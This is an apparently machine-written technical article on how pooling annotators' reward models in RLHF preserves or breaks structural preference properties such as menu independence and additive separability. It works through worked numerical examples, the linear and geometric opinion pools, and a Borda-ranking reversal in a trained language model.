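# Which structural properties of individual preferences survive when reward models are pooled

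## What does it mean to pool reward models, and which properties are at stake?

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a number. It is learned from human judgments of which responses are better. Developers of AI chatbots use these numbers to train a language model towards the responses people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgments come from many annotators, who often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical rate of agreement between them at 60 to 75%. But the language model is trained on one number per response. Pooling combines many sets of judgments, or many reward models, into that one number.

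Pooling can change the structure of a preference as well as its content. Suppose each annotator values a warm tone just as much in an inaccurate response as in an accurate one. Whether the pooled model is guaranteed to share this property depends on what the developer pools and by which formula. Much of the relevant theory predates RLHF and comes from research on voting and on combining experts' probabilities.

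### From comparisons to a trained model

Annotators rarely assign numbers themselves. In the standard set-up an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model links such picks to rewards. Write r(y) for the reward of response y, with the prompt held fixed. The model's assumption is

P(y beats y') = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y')), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

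If the two rewards are equal, y wins 50% of the time. If y's reward is higher by 1, y wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, y wins 88% of the time.

Learning runs the other way, from picks to rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual recipe: choose the function r that minimises the logistic loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of

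log(1 + exp(−(r(y+) − r(y−)))),

where y+ is the response that the annotator picked and y− the other one. A comparison that the model gets right by a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it gets wrong by the same gap adds 2.13. Conflicting labels on one pair pull against each other. If 73 of 100 annotators pick y, the loss on that pair is lowest when r(y) exceeds r(y') by about 1.

The loss depends only on the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those rewards would not change any predicted choice, so the data cannot determine where zero lies.

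For a menu M of several responses, the Luce model (or Plackett-Luce model) extends the same idea:

P(y | M) = exp(r(y)) / (sum of exp(r(z)) over all responses z in M).

With two responses on the menu, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

The reward model then guides the training of the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. Training maximises the expected reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy it started from. The exact optimum has a simple form:

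π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(β r(y)).

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy produces the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. A small distortion in the pooled reward can therefore become a large one in the chatbot's behaviour, as Halpern and colleagues note. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) instead write the optimum with exp(r/β), so a large β in their formulas keeps the policy close to the reference.

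When the reference policy is uniform over a menu and β = 1, the optimal policy is exactly the Luce model. Results about how a Luce chooser picks from a menu then also apply to what the trained policy writes.

### Four things called pooling

Suppose three annotators compare two responses, y and y'. The first strongly prefers y, with a reward gap r(y) − r(y') of 4. The other two mildly prefer y', with gaps of −1 each. If all three follow the Bradley-Terry model, they pick y with probabilities of 98%, 27% and 27%. Which response is preferred after pooling depends on what is pooled, since averaging the reward gaps favors y but a majority vote favors y'.

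| What the developer pools | Verdict for these three annotators |
|---|---|
| Scores, by their mean | y leads by a gap of 0.67 and wins 66% of the time |
| Choice probabilities, by their mean | y wins 50.7% of the time |
| Labels, in one dataset with equal shares | y leads by a gap of 0.03 and wins 50.7% of the time |
| Votes, by majority | y' wins, two to one |

Score pooling computes one reward for a response from the rewards that several models give to that same response. Coste and colleagues compare the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance across the models. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a reward function r_i for each annotator i and combine them by

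(1/α) × log(mean over i of exp(α r_i)).

This tends to the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity and to the maximum as α rises towards infinity, and they define it as the plain mean at α = 0. Hahami and colleagues reach the same expression, with α negative, by treating the scores as uncertain readings of a single reward and asking for a cautious summary. The variance penalty then approximates this expression, and equals it when the readings are normally distributed.

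The missing zero point matters for some of these formulas. Suppose that each of the three models above gives y' a score of 0. The scores of y are then 4, −1 and −1, so the minimum favours y'. Now suppose that each model's two scores sum to zero. The scores of y are then 2, −0.5 and −0.5, those of y' are −2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the minimum favours y. Both sets of scores describe the same choices by the same annotators. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, warn that the minimum and median are meaningless without a common zero, and they add a small penalty to the training loss that draws the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero. The mean does not have this problem, because adding a constant to one model's scores shifts the pooled scores of all responses to the prompt equally. It is still sensitive to scale, since a model whose scores spread twice as widely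 has twice the influence. This is one reason why Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, subtract an offset from each judge's scores and divide by a scale before averaging.

The average of choice probabilities, or linear pool, works on what annotators are likely to do and leaves their scores aside. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each annotator a Bradley-Terry model and define the pooled win probability of y over y' as the mean of the annotators' own win probabilities. Park and colleagues also consider asking annotators for probabilities outright: each annotator spreads 100% over the candidate answers, and a formula merges the distributions. In the example the strong preference of the first annotator counts for much less here than under the mean of scores, because a probability cannot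 rise above 1 however large the gap. (Averaging scores corresponds to a different way of merging probabilities, the geometric pool.)

Label pooling, the standard practice in RLHF, puts all annotators' comparisons in one dataset and fits a single reward model to it. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, observes that the usual training objective drops the annotator's identity and so fits an average rater who may correspond to no actual person. In the example, the fitted model is almost indifferent between y and y', though none of the three annotators is. With two responses and equal shares of labels, label pooling reproduces the linear pool. With three or more responses, the averaged probabilities may not match any set of scores, in which case the single model can only approximate them. Under ideal conditions, this approximation ranks responses by their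 Borda scores, which are their average win rates.

A vote keeps the direction of preferences but discards their strength. Ordinary pipelines often include voting without labelling it as such. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems collect several judgments on a pair, use the majority's choice as the label and treat the split as noise. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes more explicit voting, with social choice functions that take everyone's ranking and return a winner, alongside personal reward models that are each a weighted combination of shared components. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) centres its comparison on this difference. A vote on sampled responses therefore usually supplies training data for a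 reward model and cannot replace it.

### Members that differ by error

Much of the work on score pooling studies ensembles rather than disagreement between people. An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same job, whose combined score should be harder for a policy to exploit than any single score. Coste and colleagues train five models on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the layer that outputs the score and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrain five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tune each of them five times, which gives 25 reward models per task and model size. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains three models on random resamples of the data and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026)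 uses four different language models as evaluators, and the reward is the average log-probability they assign to the answer "Yes".

The members of such an ensemble differ in their errors, not in their values. Afrin and Shihab make this explicit by modeling a judge's score as the true quality of the response, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error that varies with the response. Averaging shrinks the part of the error peculiar to each judge but not the part they share. With five equally noisy judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error of the mean still has 60% of a single judge's variance.

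When three annotators want different things, the formula has no true quality for the average to converge on. The arithmetic is the same as for an ensemble, as the formula common to Park and Hahami shows, but the standard of success is different. An ensemble is good if its scores are close to the truth. When people's values differ, one thing we can still check is whether the pooled preference keeps what all of them have in common, including any structure their preferences share.

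### Four structural properties

We describe a response by its tone t (warm or curt) and its accuracy a (accurate or inaccurate). We write r(t, a) for the reward that one annotator gives to the combination.

Menu independence means that the relative chance of choosing y over y' does not change with the other responses on offer:

P(y | M) / P(y' | M) = P(y | N) / P(y' | N) for all menus M and N that contain both.

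Suppose an annotator picks a warm accurate response over a curt accurate one two times out of three. We then add a warm inaccurate response that the annotator likes as much as the curt accurate one. Under menu independence, the odds between the first two stay at two to one, so the probabilities of choosing the three responses become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every Luce chooser has this property because the formula's denominator cancels when one choice probability is divided by another.

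Preferential independence concerns the attributes of a single response. Which level of an attribute the annotator prefers does not change with the levels of the other attributes:

r(t, a) ≥ r(t', a) if and only if r(t, a') ≥ r(t', a'), for all t, t', a and a'.

An annotator satisfies this condition for tone if they prefer warm responses to curt ones whether or not the responses are accurate, but not if they prefer warmth in a correct answer and curtness in a false one. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on representing preferences that hold "other things being equal", gives a more general form of the condition, with further attributes held fixed, and notes that it is weak. The condition doesn't determine trade-offs, such as how much accuracy a warmer tone is worth.

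Additive separability does settle trade-offs. The reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one attribute only:

r(t, a) = u(t) + v(a).

Additive separability requires warmth to add the same amount to every response. Suppose an annotator gives 0 to a curt and inaccurate response, 1 to a warm and inaccurate one, 3 to a curt and accurate one, and 5 to a warm and accurate one. Preferential independence holds, because the annotator prefers warm to curt at both levels of accuracy and accurate to inaccurate at both levels of tone. Additive separability fails, because warmth adds 1 to an inaccurate response and 2 to an accurate one. Lowering the 5 to a 4 would make the scores additive without changing the ranking, but the new scores would not match the choices of a Bradley-Terry annotator, who picks the warm response over the curt one 73% of the time when both are inaccurate and 88% of the time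 when both are accurate.

Conditional indifference means that once some attributes are fixed at given levels, changes in certain others make no difference to the annotator:

r(t, a0) = r(t', a0) for all t and t', at a particular level a0.

The natural example is an annotator who does not care about tone when a response is inaccurate. Shown a warm falsehood and a curt one, this annotator picks each half the time. If the same annotator does care about tone in accurate responses, the preference is not additively separable, and it also violates preferential independence for tone, because a tie at one level of accuracy becomes a strict preference at the other. An annotator's preferences can therefore be orderly and still have only some of the four properties.

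Writers use "context-independence" for both menu independence, where the context is the set of other responses, and preferential independence, where it is the rest of the same response. Menu independence can hold without preferential independence. For example, the annotator who dislikes warm falsehoods can follow Luce's choice rule exactly, with rewards that depend jointly on tone and accuracy. Reward-learning papers also use "hidden context" for information that affects the judgments but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was.

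Two other properties need the same scrutiny. The first is that a single score of the Luce form accounts for all of a person's choices. The second is consistency over time, meaning that a person who ranks a course of action first today still ranks it first when its later steps come due.

### Properties of preferences and properties of rules

All of these are properties of a preference, and one can check them on a single annotator or reward model without knowing where it came from. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, deals largely with properties of the pooling rule instead. The six conditions that Park and colleagues impose on their formula include symmetry, under which exchanging two annotators' rewards changes nothing. Halpern and colleagues discuss unanimity, or Pareto optimality, which requires the pooled preference to rank one option strictly above another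 whenever every individual does. Pareto indifference, the counterpart for ties, requires the pooled preference to rank two options equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. Fairness to all annotators also depends on how the rule treats its inputs, so one cannot establish it by inspecting the finished reward model alone.

Economists call menu independence "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the same phrase also names a different condition in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Arrow's condition applies to voting rules and requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the individuals rank those two.

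A pooling rule can preserve structural properties without treating annotators fairly, or the reverse. Copying the first annotator's reward model and discarding the rest preserves every structural property that the annotators share, but it is unfair to everyone else. Majority voting treats all annotators alike, but it can turn consistent individual rankings into a cycle in which each response loses to another.

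A structural property survives pooling if the pooled preference has it whenever every individual preference does, whatever else the individuals disagree about. Showing that a property survives requires a proof, but one set of annotators for whom it fails is enough to show that it doesn't. Where pooling yields only probabilities or votes, with no underlying score, "preferred" means winning more than half of the comparisons and "indifferent" means winning exactly half.

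## How is averaging rewards related to pooling probabilities?

If annotators follow the Luce model, averaging their rewards produces the same choices as geometrically pooling their choice probabilities. Theorems that statisticians proved decades ago about combining experts' forecasts therefore also apply to averaged reward models.

### From mean rewards to the geometric pool

Give annotator i the reward function r_i and the weight w_i, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. On a given menu, the annotator picks y with probability

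P_i(y) = exp(r_i(y)) / Z_i,

where the normalising sum Z_i adds up exp(r_i(z)) over all responses z on the menu. To form the geometric pool, raise each probability to the power of the annotator's weight and multiply:

P_1(y)^(w_1) × ... × P_n(y)^(w_n) = exp(w_1 r_1(y) + ... + w_n r_n(y)) / (Z_1^(w_1) × ... × Z_n^(w_n)).

The exponent on the right is the weighted mean of the rewards. The denominator is the same for every response, so it cancels when we rescale the products to sum to one. This gives the Luce model with the mean reward.

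In the earlier example, the three annotators have reward gaps between y and y' of 4, −1 and −1, and pick y with probabilities of 98%, 27% and 27%. With equal weights, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 0.414 for y and 0.213 for y'. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives y a probability of 66%, the same as the probability given by the mean reward gap of 0.67.

For a pair of responses, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the geometric pool averages log-odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes the same equivalence for ensembles of neural networks that make yes-or-no predictions, where developers often average the members' logits, which are log-odds. Log-odds are unbounded, so an annotator who is nearly certain has a large influence. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another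 gives it 50%. Their geometric pool is about 3%, and their linear pool is 25%.

The same algebra covers trained policies. Suppose a developer trains one policy per annotator, all from the same reference policy and with the same β, and each reaches the exact optimum, proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(β r_i(y)). The weighted geometric mean of these policies is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(w_1 + ... + w_n) × exp(β × (w_1 r_1(y) + ... + w_n r_n(y))).

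Since the weights sum to one, the reference policy appears exactly once, and the result is the policy that training on the mean reward would produce. Real training only approximates the optimum, so in practice the match is approximate.

The pooled preference is no stronger than the individual ones only if the weights sum to one. If the developer added the rewards of three annotators who each pick y 73% of the time, the pooled model would pick y 95% of the time. Such an increase can be right when the probabilities are based on evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, consider experts who each reach a probability of 90% from separate private information. Together the experts have more information than any one of them, so the group's probability should exceed 90%, and Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. But annotators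 who report their own tastes are not giving evidence about a common fact, so if all of them pick y 73% of the time, we have no reason to attribute a stronger preference to the group.

Both pools are also compromises that minimise an average divergence from the annotators' distributions P_i. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P, Q) is the sum over responses of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y)), and it is large when P puts substantial probability where Q puts almost none. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the geometric pool is the distribution P that minimises the weighted mean of KL(P, P_i), and that the linear pool minimises the weighted mean of KL(P_i, P). Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, finds the same pairing. The geometric pool therefore puts little probability on responses that some annotator almost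 never picks, while the linear pool keeps some probability on every response that some annotator often picks.

The drift penalty in RLHF has the form KL(π, π_ref), and this direction of the KL divergence leads to the geometric pool. Geometric pooling can therefore arise without anyone choosing it. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) studies connected agents that learn from preferences under such a penalty, and finds that each agent's reference is the weighted geometric mean of its neighbours' distributions.

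### A family of rewards and a family of pools

The plain mean is the case α = 0 of the score-pooling family that Park and colleagues define:

R_α(y) = (1/α) × log(mean over i of exp(α r_i(y))).

They also define a family of pools for probabilities:

P_α(y) is proportional to (sum over i of P_i(y)^α)^(1/α),

with the equally weighted geometric pool at α = 0. The last column of the table applies this second family to two annotators who pick y over y' with probabilities of 60% and 20%.

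| α | Pooled reward | Pooled probability | Pooled chance of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | minimum | minimum, rescaled | 33% |
| 0 | mean | geometric pool | 38% |
| 1 | log of the mean of exp(r_i) | linear pool | 40% |
| → ∞ | maximum | maximum, rescaled | 43% |

A theorem by Park and colleagues connects the two families. If annotators follow the Luce model and all the reward functions share a lower bound, then for every α, P_α equals the choice probabilities of a Luce model with reward R_α.

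The proof uses a stronger assumption. Rearranging the Luce formula gives r_i(y) = log P_i(y) + log Z_i, where Z_i is annotator i's normalising sum, and Park and colleagues set log Z_i to the same constant for every annotator. The two families then match, because a shared constant shifts the pooled rewards of all responses equally. But neither a common lower bound nor the common upper bound they invoke in the proof makes the normalising sums equal. The match holds without this assumption only at α = 0, where the normalising sums cancel even when they differ.

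At α = 1 we can see exactly what goes wrong. Since exp(r_i(y)) = Z_i × P_i(y),

exp(R_1(y)) = (Z_1 P_1(y) + ... + Z_n P_n(y)) / n.

A Luce model with reward R_1 is therefore a linear pool in which each annotator's weight is proportional to their normalising sum, Z_i. The weights are equal only if these sums are equal. We cannot tell from the annotators' choices whether they are, because adding a constant c to all of an annotator's scores multiplies Z_i by exp(c) without changing that annotator's choices.

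The effect is considerable, as the next table shows for the earlier example of three annotators with gaps of 4, −1 and −1. Their equally weighted linear pool gives y a probability of 51%. The rows all describe the same annotators making the same choices, and differ only in the zero point of the scores.

| Convention for each annotator | Scores of y | Scores of y' | Chance of y at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
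| y' scores 0 | 4, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 95% |
| The lower score is 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 90% |
| The two scores sum to 0 | 2, −0.5, −0.5 | −2, 0.5, 0.5 | 71% |
| The higher score is 0 | 0, −1, −1 | −4, 0, 0 | 46% |
| The normalising sum is 1 | −0.02, −1.31, −1.31 | −4.02, −0.31, −0.31 | 51% |

When the lower score is 0, the annotators share a lower bound, as the theorem requires, yet the pooled chance of y is 90%, not 51%. When the higher score is 0, the pooled preference reverses. Averaging the scores gives y a 66% chance in all five rows.

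A developer can force agreement on a fixed menu by subtracting log Z_i from each annotator's scores. The correction holds only for that menu, because adding a response raises different annotators' normalising sums by different factors. A language model's menu is every text it could write, so nobody can compute the sums exactly. The link between mean rewards and the geometric pool is therefore much more robust than the one between α = 1 and the linear pool.

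### Two tests of consistency

Statisticians often judge a pool by whether its result depends on when the pooling happens. An event is any set of responses, such as all refusals. A pool satisfies marginalization if an event's pooled probability is the same whether we pool first and then add up the probabilities of its responses, or add them up for each annotator and then pool the totals. Dietrich and List report an equivalent condition, that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities individuals give to that event.

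Merging responses before or after linear pooling gives the same probabilities, because a mean of sums is a sum of means, but with geometric pooling the order can change them. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give an example about rain forecasts whose numbers also fit a choice between a refusal and two wordings of an answer. Suppose two annotators each pick the refusal half the time. One picks the long wording with probability 1/3 and the short one with probability 1/6, and the other does the reverse. Geometric pooling gives the refusal 50% if we merge the two wordings first, and 51.5% if we pool all three responses.

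The gap grows as the annotators disagree more over wording. Suppose one annotator splits the remaining 50% into 49% for the first wording and 1% for the second, and the other does the reverse. The geometric pool then gives the refusal 78%, although each annotator picks it only half the time. By the equivalence above, a Luce chooser with the mean of their rewards would also refuse 78% of the time. Averaging rewards favours responses that no one strongly dislikes, and here each wording has an annotator who almost never picks it.

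This failure also affects combining language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a first token is the total probability of all responses that begin with it. Geometrically pooling the next-token probabilities at each step therefore does not always give the same result as geometrically pooling the probabilities of whole responses, and it may not reproduce the policy trained on the mean reward.

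The other test concerns conditioning. When people learn something, they multiply the probability of each possibility y by a positive number L(y), its likelihood, and rescale. Learning for certain that an event has occurred is the limiting case in which L is 1 inside the event and 0 outside it. A pooling rule passes the test if the result is the same whether everyone updates on the same L before pooling or the group updates afterwards. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit Albert Madansky with naming this requirement external Bayesianity.

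For a Luce chooser, multiplying by L(y) amounts to adding log L(y) to the reward, so L could represent a bonus that all annotators agree to give, say for citing a source. Dietrich and List give a short proof that the geometric pool passes this test. The factor L enters the product as L^(w_1) × ... × L^(w_n), which equals L when the weights sum to one. The earlier result about policies is the special case where L is the reference policy.

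With a linear pool, the result depends on whether a shared bonus is applied before or after pooling. Suppose one annotator picks y over y' 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so their linear pool is 50%. A shared bonus of log 4 (about 1.39) for y multiplies its odds by four. If we pool first, the bonus raises y from 50% to 80%. If we apply the bonus to each annotator first, their probabilities become 97% and 31%, which average to 64%. The geometric pool gives 80% in either order. When the update removes responses from the menu, this dependence on order means that the linear pool loses menu independence.

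Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this failure is always a fault. They cite Howard Raiffa's theorem that, for a linear pool to stay consistent when the group learns that an event occurred, each person's weight must change in proportion to the probability they had given it. In their example, two equally expert racegoers learn that a horse won yesterday. Only one had thought this likely, so it seems reasonable to trust that one more from then on. The argument carries over to an ensemble of reward models that estimate one true quality, since good predictions are a reason to give a model more weight. It has little force for annotators with different values, because a shared bonus for citations is not evidence of whose taste was better and so gives no reason to change anyone's weight.

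### Why no pool passes both tests

For menus of more than two responses, linear pools are the only pooling rules that satisfy marginalization and respect unanimity, which means the group adopts the annotators' probabilities when they are all identical. Dietrich and List attribute this result to János Aczél and Carl Wagner and to Kevin McConway. Marginalization is this restrictive because pooled probabilities must add up correctly for every way of grouping the responses, which forces the formula to be a weighted mean with the same weights for every event.

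The corresponding result for the geometric pool needs more conditions. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, state that external Bayesianity and unanimity are enough to single it out, but Dietrich and List point out that these conditions also permit pools whose weights depend on the annotators' probabilities. Genest, in his 1983 thesis *Towards a consensus of opinion*, gets uniqueness by also requiring that the pooled value of each response, before rescaling, be a fixed function of the probabilities annotators give that response. He also needs a sufficiently rich set of possibilities.

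With three or more responses, a pool that satisfies marginalization and unanimity must be linear. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one annotator has all the weight. So a pool that satisfies unanimity and passes both tests must be a dictatorship, which copies one annotator.

With only two responses, there is nothing to merge, so the conflict disappears and the geometric pool passes both tests. Standard preference data consist of pairwise comparisons, so a developer who checks a pooled model one pair at a time will not see the conflict. It appears when the model has to spread probability over more than two responses, as every trained policy does.

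### Separable rewards and independent attributes

The same move between rewards and probabilities turns additive separability into a familiar statistical property. Describe responses again by tone t and accuracy a, and suppose that every combination is possible, so that the responses form a full grid. Suppose also that tone and accuracy are independent under the reference policy, which means that π_ref(t, a) = p(t) × q(a), with all these probabilities positive. If the reward is additively separable, r(t, a) = u(t) + v(a), the optimal policy is

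π(t, a) proportional to [p(t) × exp(β u(t))] × [q(a) × exp(β v(a))].

One bracket depends only on tone and the other only on accuracy, so the two attributes are independent under the trained policy as well.

The converse also holds. If the trained policy factorises as π(t, a) = f(t) × g(a), then solving for the reward gives

r(t, a) = (1/β) × log(f(t) / p(t)) + (1/β) × log(g(a) / q(a)) + a constant,

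which is additively separable.

For the annotator described earlier, warmth adds 1 to the reward of an inaccurate response and 2 to the reward of an accurate one. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy is warm in 73% of its inaccurate responses and 88% of its accurate ones, so tone and accuracy are correlated. If warmth added 1 in both cases, both figures would be 73%.

Both conditions on the set-up are necessary. If warm inaccurate responses could not occur, every inaccurate response would be curt, so warmth and accuracy would be dependent even under a separable reward. If the reference policy already tended to be warmer when accurate, training on a separable reward would preserve that association, because it would multiply the odds of warmth by the same factor for accurate and inaccurate responses.

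Under these conditions, a pooled reward stays additively separable exactly when the attributes stay independent under the pooled policy. Pennock and Wellman give an example with two yes-or-no events that two agents both consider independent. One agent assigns them probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the other assigns 80% and 60%. In the equally weighted geometric pool, the events are still independent, with probabilities of 67% and 55%. However, no reasonable pool can preserve every independence that individuals might share.

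## Does a comparison still ignore the other responses on offer?

Whether menu independence survives depends on what the developer pools. A pooled score computed separately for each response always has it, but an average of choice probabilities usually doesn't. A reward model trained on pooled labels also has it, but which response the model ranks first can depend on what other responses the annotators compared.

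### Two conditions with one name

Menu independence, formulated by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, and Arrow's condition on voting rules are both called "independence of irrelevant alternatives." Luce's condition applies when the menu changes but people's preferences stay the same, while Arrow's applies when people's other preferences change but everyone's ranking of the two options being compared stays the same.

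Because the two conditions share a name, some papers seem to contradict each other. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) criticize RLHF for assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives, while in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) criticize it for violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that both criticisms can be correct, because the first concerns Luce's condition and the second Arrow's.

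Averaging scores fails Arrow's condition as he stated it, because the average depends on more than rankings. If three annotators have reward gaps of 4, −1 and −1 between y and y', the average favors y. If the first annotator's gap shrinks to 1, the average favors y', although nobody's ranking has changed. But if the annotators are Luce choosers, the size of each gap can be computed from how often that annotator chooses y over y'. The mean gap then depends only on these choice probabilities, so it satisfies a version of Arrow's condition that uses them in place of rankings. This version rests on the debatable assumption that a person who chooses more consistently also cares more. An annotator who picks y 98% of the time may only be more careful than one who picks it 73% of the time.

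### Pooled scores and averaged probabilities

Suppose the pooled reward of a response is some function f of the individual rewards of that response, and of nothing else:

R(y) = f(r_1(y), ..., r_n(y)).

If the pooled model chooses by the Luce formula, it has menu independence, because R(y) and R(y') do not change with the menu. This holds whether the function f is the mean, the minimum, the mean minus a variance penalty or any member of the family that Park and colleagues define, and f does not have to be fair or sensible.

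Averaging choice probabilities, by contrast, can make the comparison between two responses depend on what else is on offer. Suppose two annotators follow the Luce model, with choice weights exp(r) of (8, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 7) for the responses a, b and c. The table shows how often each annotator picks each response, and the results of the two equally weighted pools with and without c on the menu.

| | a | b | c | Odds of a over b |
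|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8 |
| Annotator 2 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Linear pool, with c | 45% | 15% | 40% | 3 |
| Linear pool, without c | 61% | 39% | – | 1.57 |
| Geometric pool, with c | 41% | 21% | 38% | 2 |
| Geometric pool, without c | 67% | 33% | – | 2 |

Both annotators have menu independence, but in their linear pool the odds of a over b fall from 3 to 1.57 when c is removed. With c on the menu, the first annotator picks a or b 90% of the time, compared with only 30% for the second, who usually picks c. The first annotator therefore has three times as much influence on the pooled odds between a and b. Without c, both always pick a or b, so they have equal influence.

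The shift can be large enough to reverse a preference. With choice weights of (6, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 45), the linear pool favours a over b by 31% to 19% when c is present, but removing c makes it favour b by 57% to 43%.

The pooled pairwise choices of the original two annotators do not fit any reward function either. Averaging their win probabilities for each pair and taking the log-odds of the result gives

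- 0.452 for a over b,
- −0.571 for b over c,
- 0.028 for a over c.

In a Bradley-Terry model these numbers are reward gaps, so the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two. That sum is −0.119, so even the sign is wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the general condition: pairwise data fit a Bradley-Terry reward if and only if the odds of y over y' have the form h(y)/h(y') for some function h.

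### Why label pooling ranks by average win rate

Label pooling fits a reward model to such data anyway. To see what the fit does, fix a prompt and suppose that the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution D. Suppose also that labels are unlimited and that the reward model can give every response any score. Let P(y beats z) be the share of labels that favour y over z, or 1/2 if y and z are the same response. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a response z drawn from D:

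B(y) = mean over z of P(y beats z).

The fitted reward ranks responses by this score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF with uniformly sampled pairs, and Halpern and colleagues give a proof for any D. It starts from the expected logistic loss,

−(mean over y and z of P(y beats z) × log sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))).

A small increase in r(y) changes this loss at the rate

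D(y) × (mean over z of [sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)]).

At the minimum the rate is zero for every response, which gives the first-order condition

B(y) = mean over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)).

The fitted model reproduces every response's average win rate, though it can be wrong about individual pairs. The average win rate it predicts for a response y depends on y only through r(y) and rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

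In the example with weights (8, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 7), if annotators compare all pairs equally often, c wins 56.6% of its comparisons, a 55.9% and b 37.5%. The fitted model ranks c first, even though a beats c in 50.7% of their direct comparisons, because c beats b slightly more often than a beats b. If the developer had left b out of the data, the model would have ranked a above c. The model ranks c first whenever b makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison.

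The finished model still satisfies Luce's condition because each response has one fixed score, so the other responses on offer don't affect a comparison between two. The comparison does depend on which other responses were in the training data. Pooling causes this dependence, since the model would fit a single Bradley-Terry annotator exactly whichever responses the developer compared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when each annotator chooses without noise, a response's Borda score is its average percentile across the annotators' rankings of the compared responses. Adding a response that an annotator ranks between a and b widens the gap between a's and b's percentiles in that annotator's ranking, while adding one ranked below both leaves the number of places between them unchanged.

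### A reversal in a trained language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues produced such a reversal with a language model. Their simulated population has five people who choose a favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. With only red and blue on offer, blue wins three votes to two. When green is added, red wins seven of the ten votes in its comparisons with the other colours, and blue wins six of ten. Adding green widens red's lead over blue from one place to two in the first two people's rankings, but blue's lead over red stays at one place in the other three.

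For each version of the population, they generated 2,048 comparisons, drawing two colours and one person for each. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning. Both models started from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The trained policy almost never answered red when the options were red and blue, but almost always did when the options included green.

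The training settings largely explain why the switch was nearly total. The best Bradley-Terry fit to the three-colour population gives red a reward only about 0.3 higher than blue's. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy would answer red about 1.4 times as often as blue. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, so even a small difference in reward could lead the model to give one answer almost every time. The experiment shows that a standard pipeline follows the Borda ranking when annotators have these preferences. It used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it can't show how often real preferences have this pattern.

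As an alternative they propose the maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns a probability distribution over responses instead of a single winner. Define the margin of y over y' as

M(y, y') = P(y beats y') − P(y' beats y).

A distribution p over responses is a maximal lottery if no other distribution q beats it on average, meaning that the expected margin of a draw from p over a draw from q is at least zero for every q. At least one maximal lottery always exists. If some response wins a majority against every other, the lottery puts all its probability on that response, so blue wins with or without green. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several responses.

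Maura-Rivero and colleagues approximated this lottery with self-play, rewarding each answer by how often the population prefers it to other answers sampled from the same policy. The resulting policy chose blue with probability close to one in both versions. Its task was easier than the standard policy's in one respect, because its training used the population's pairwise percentages directly from the dataset instead of learning them with a reward model.

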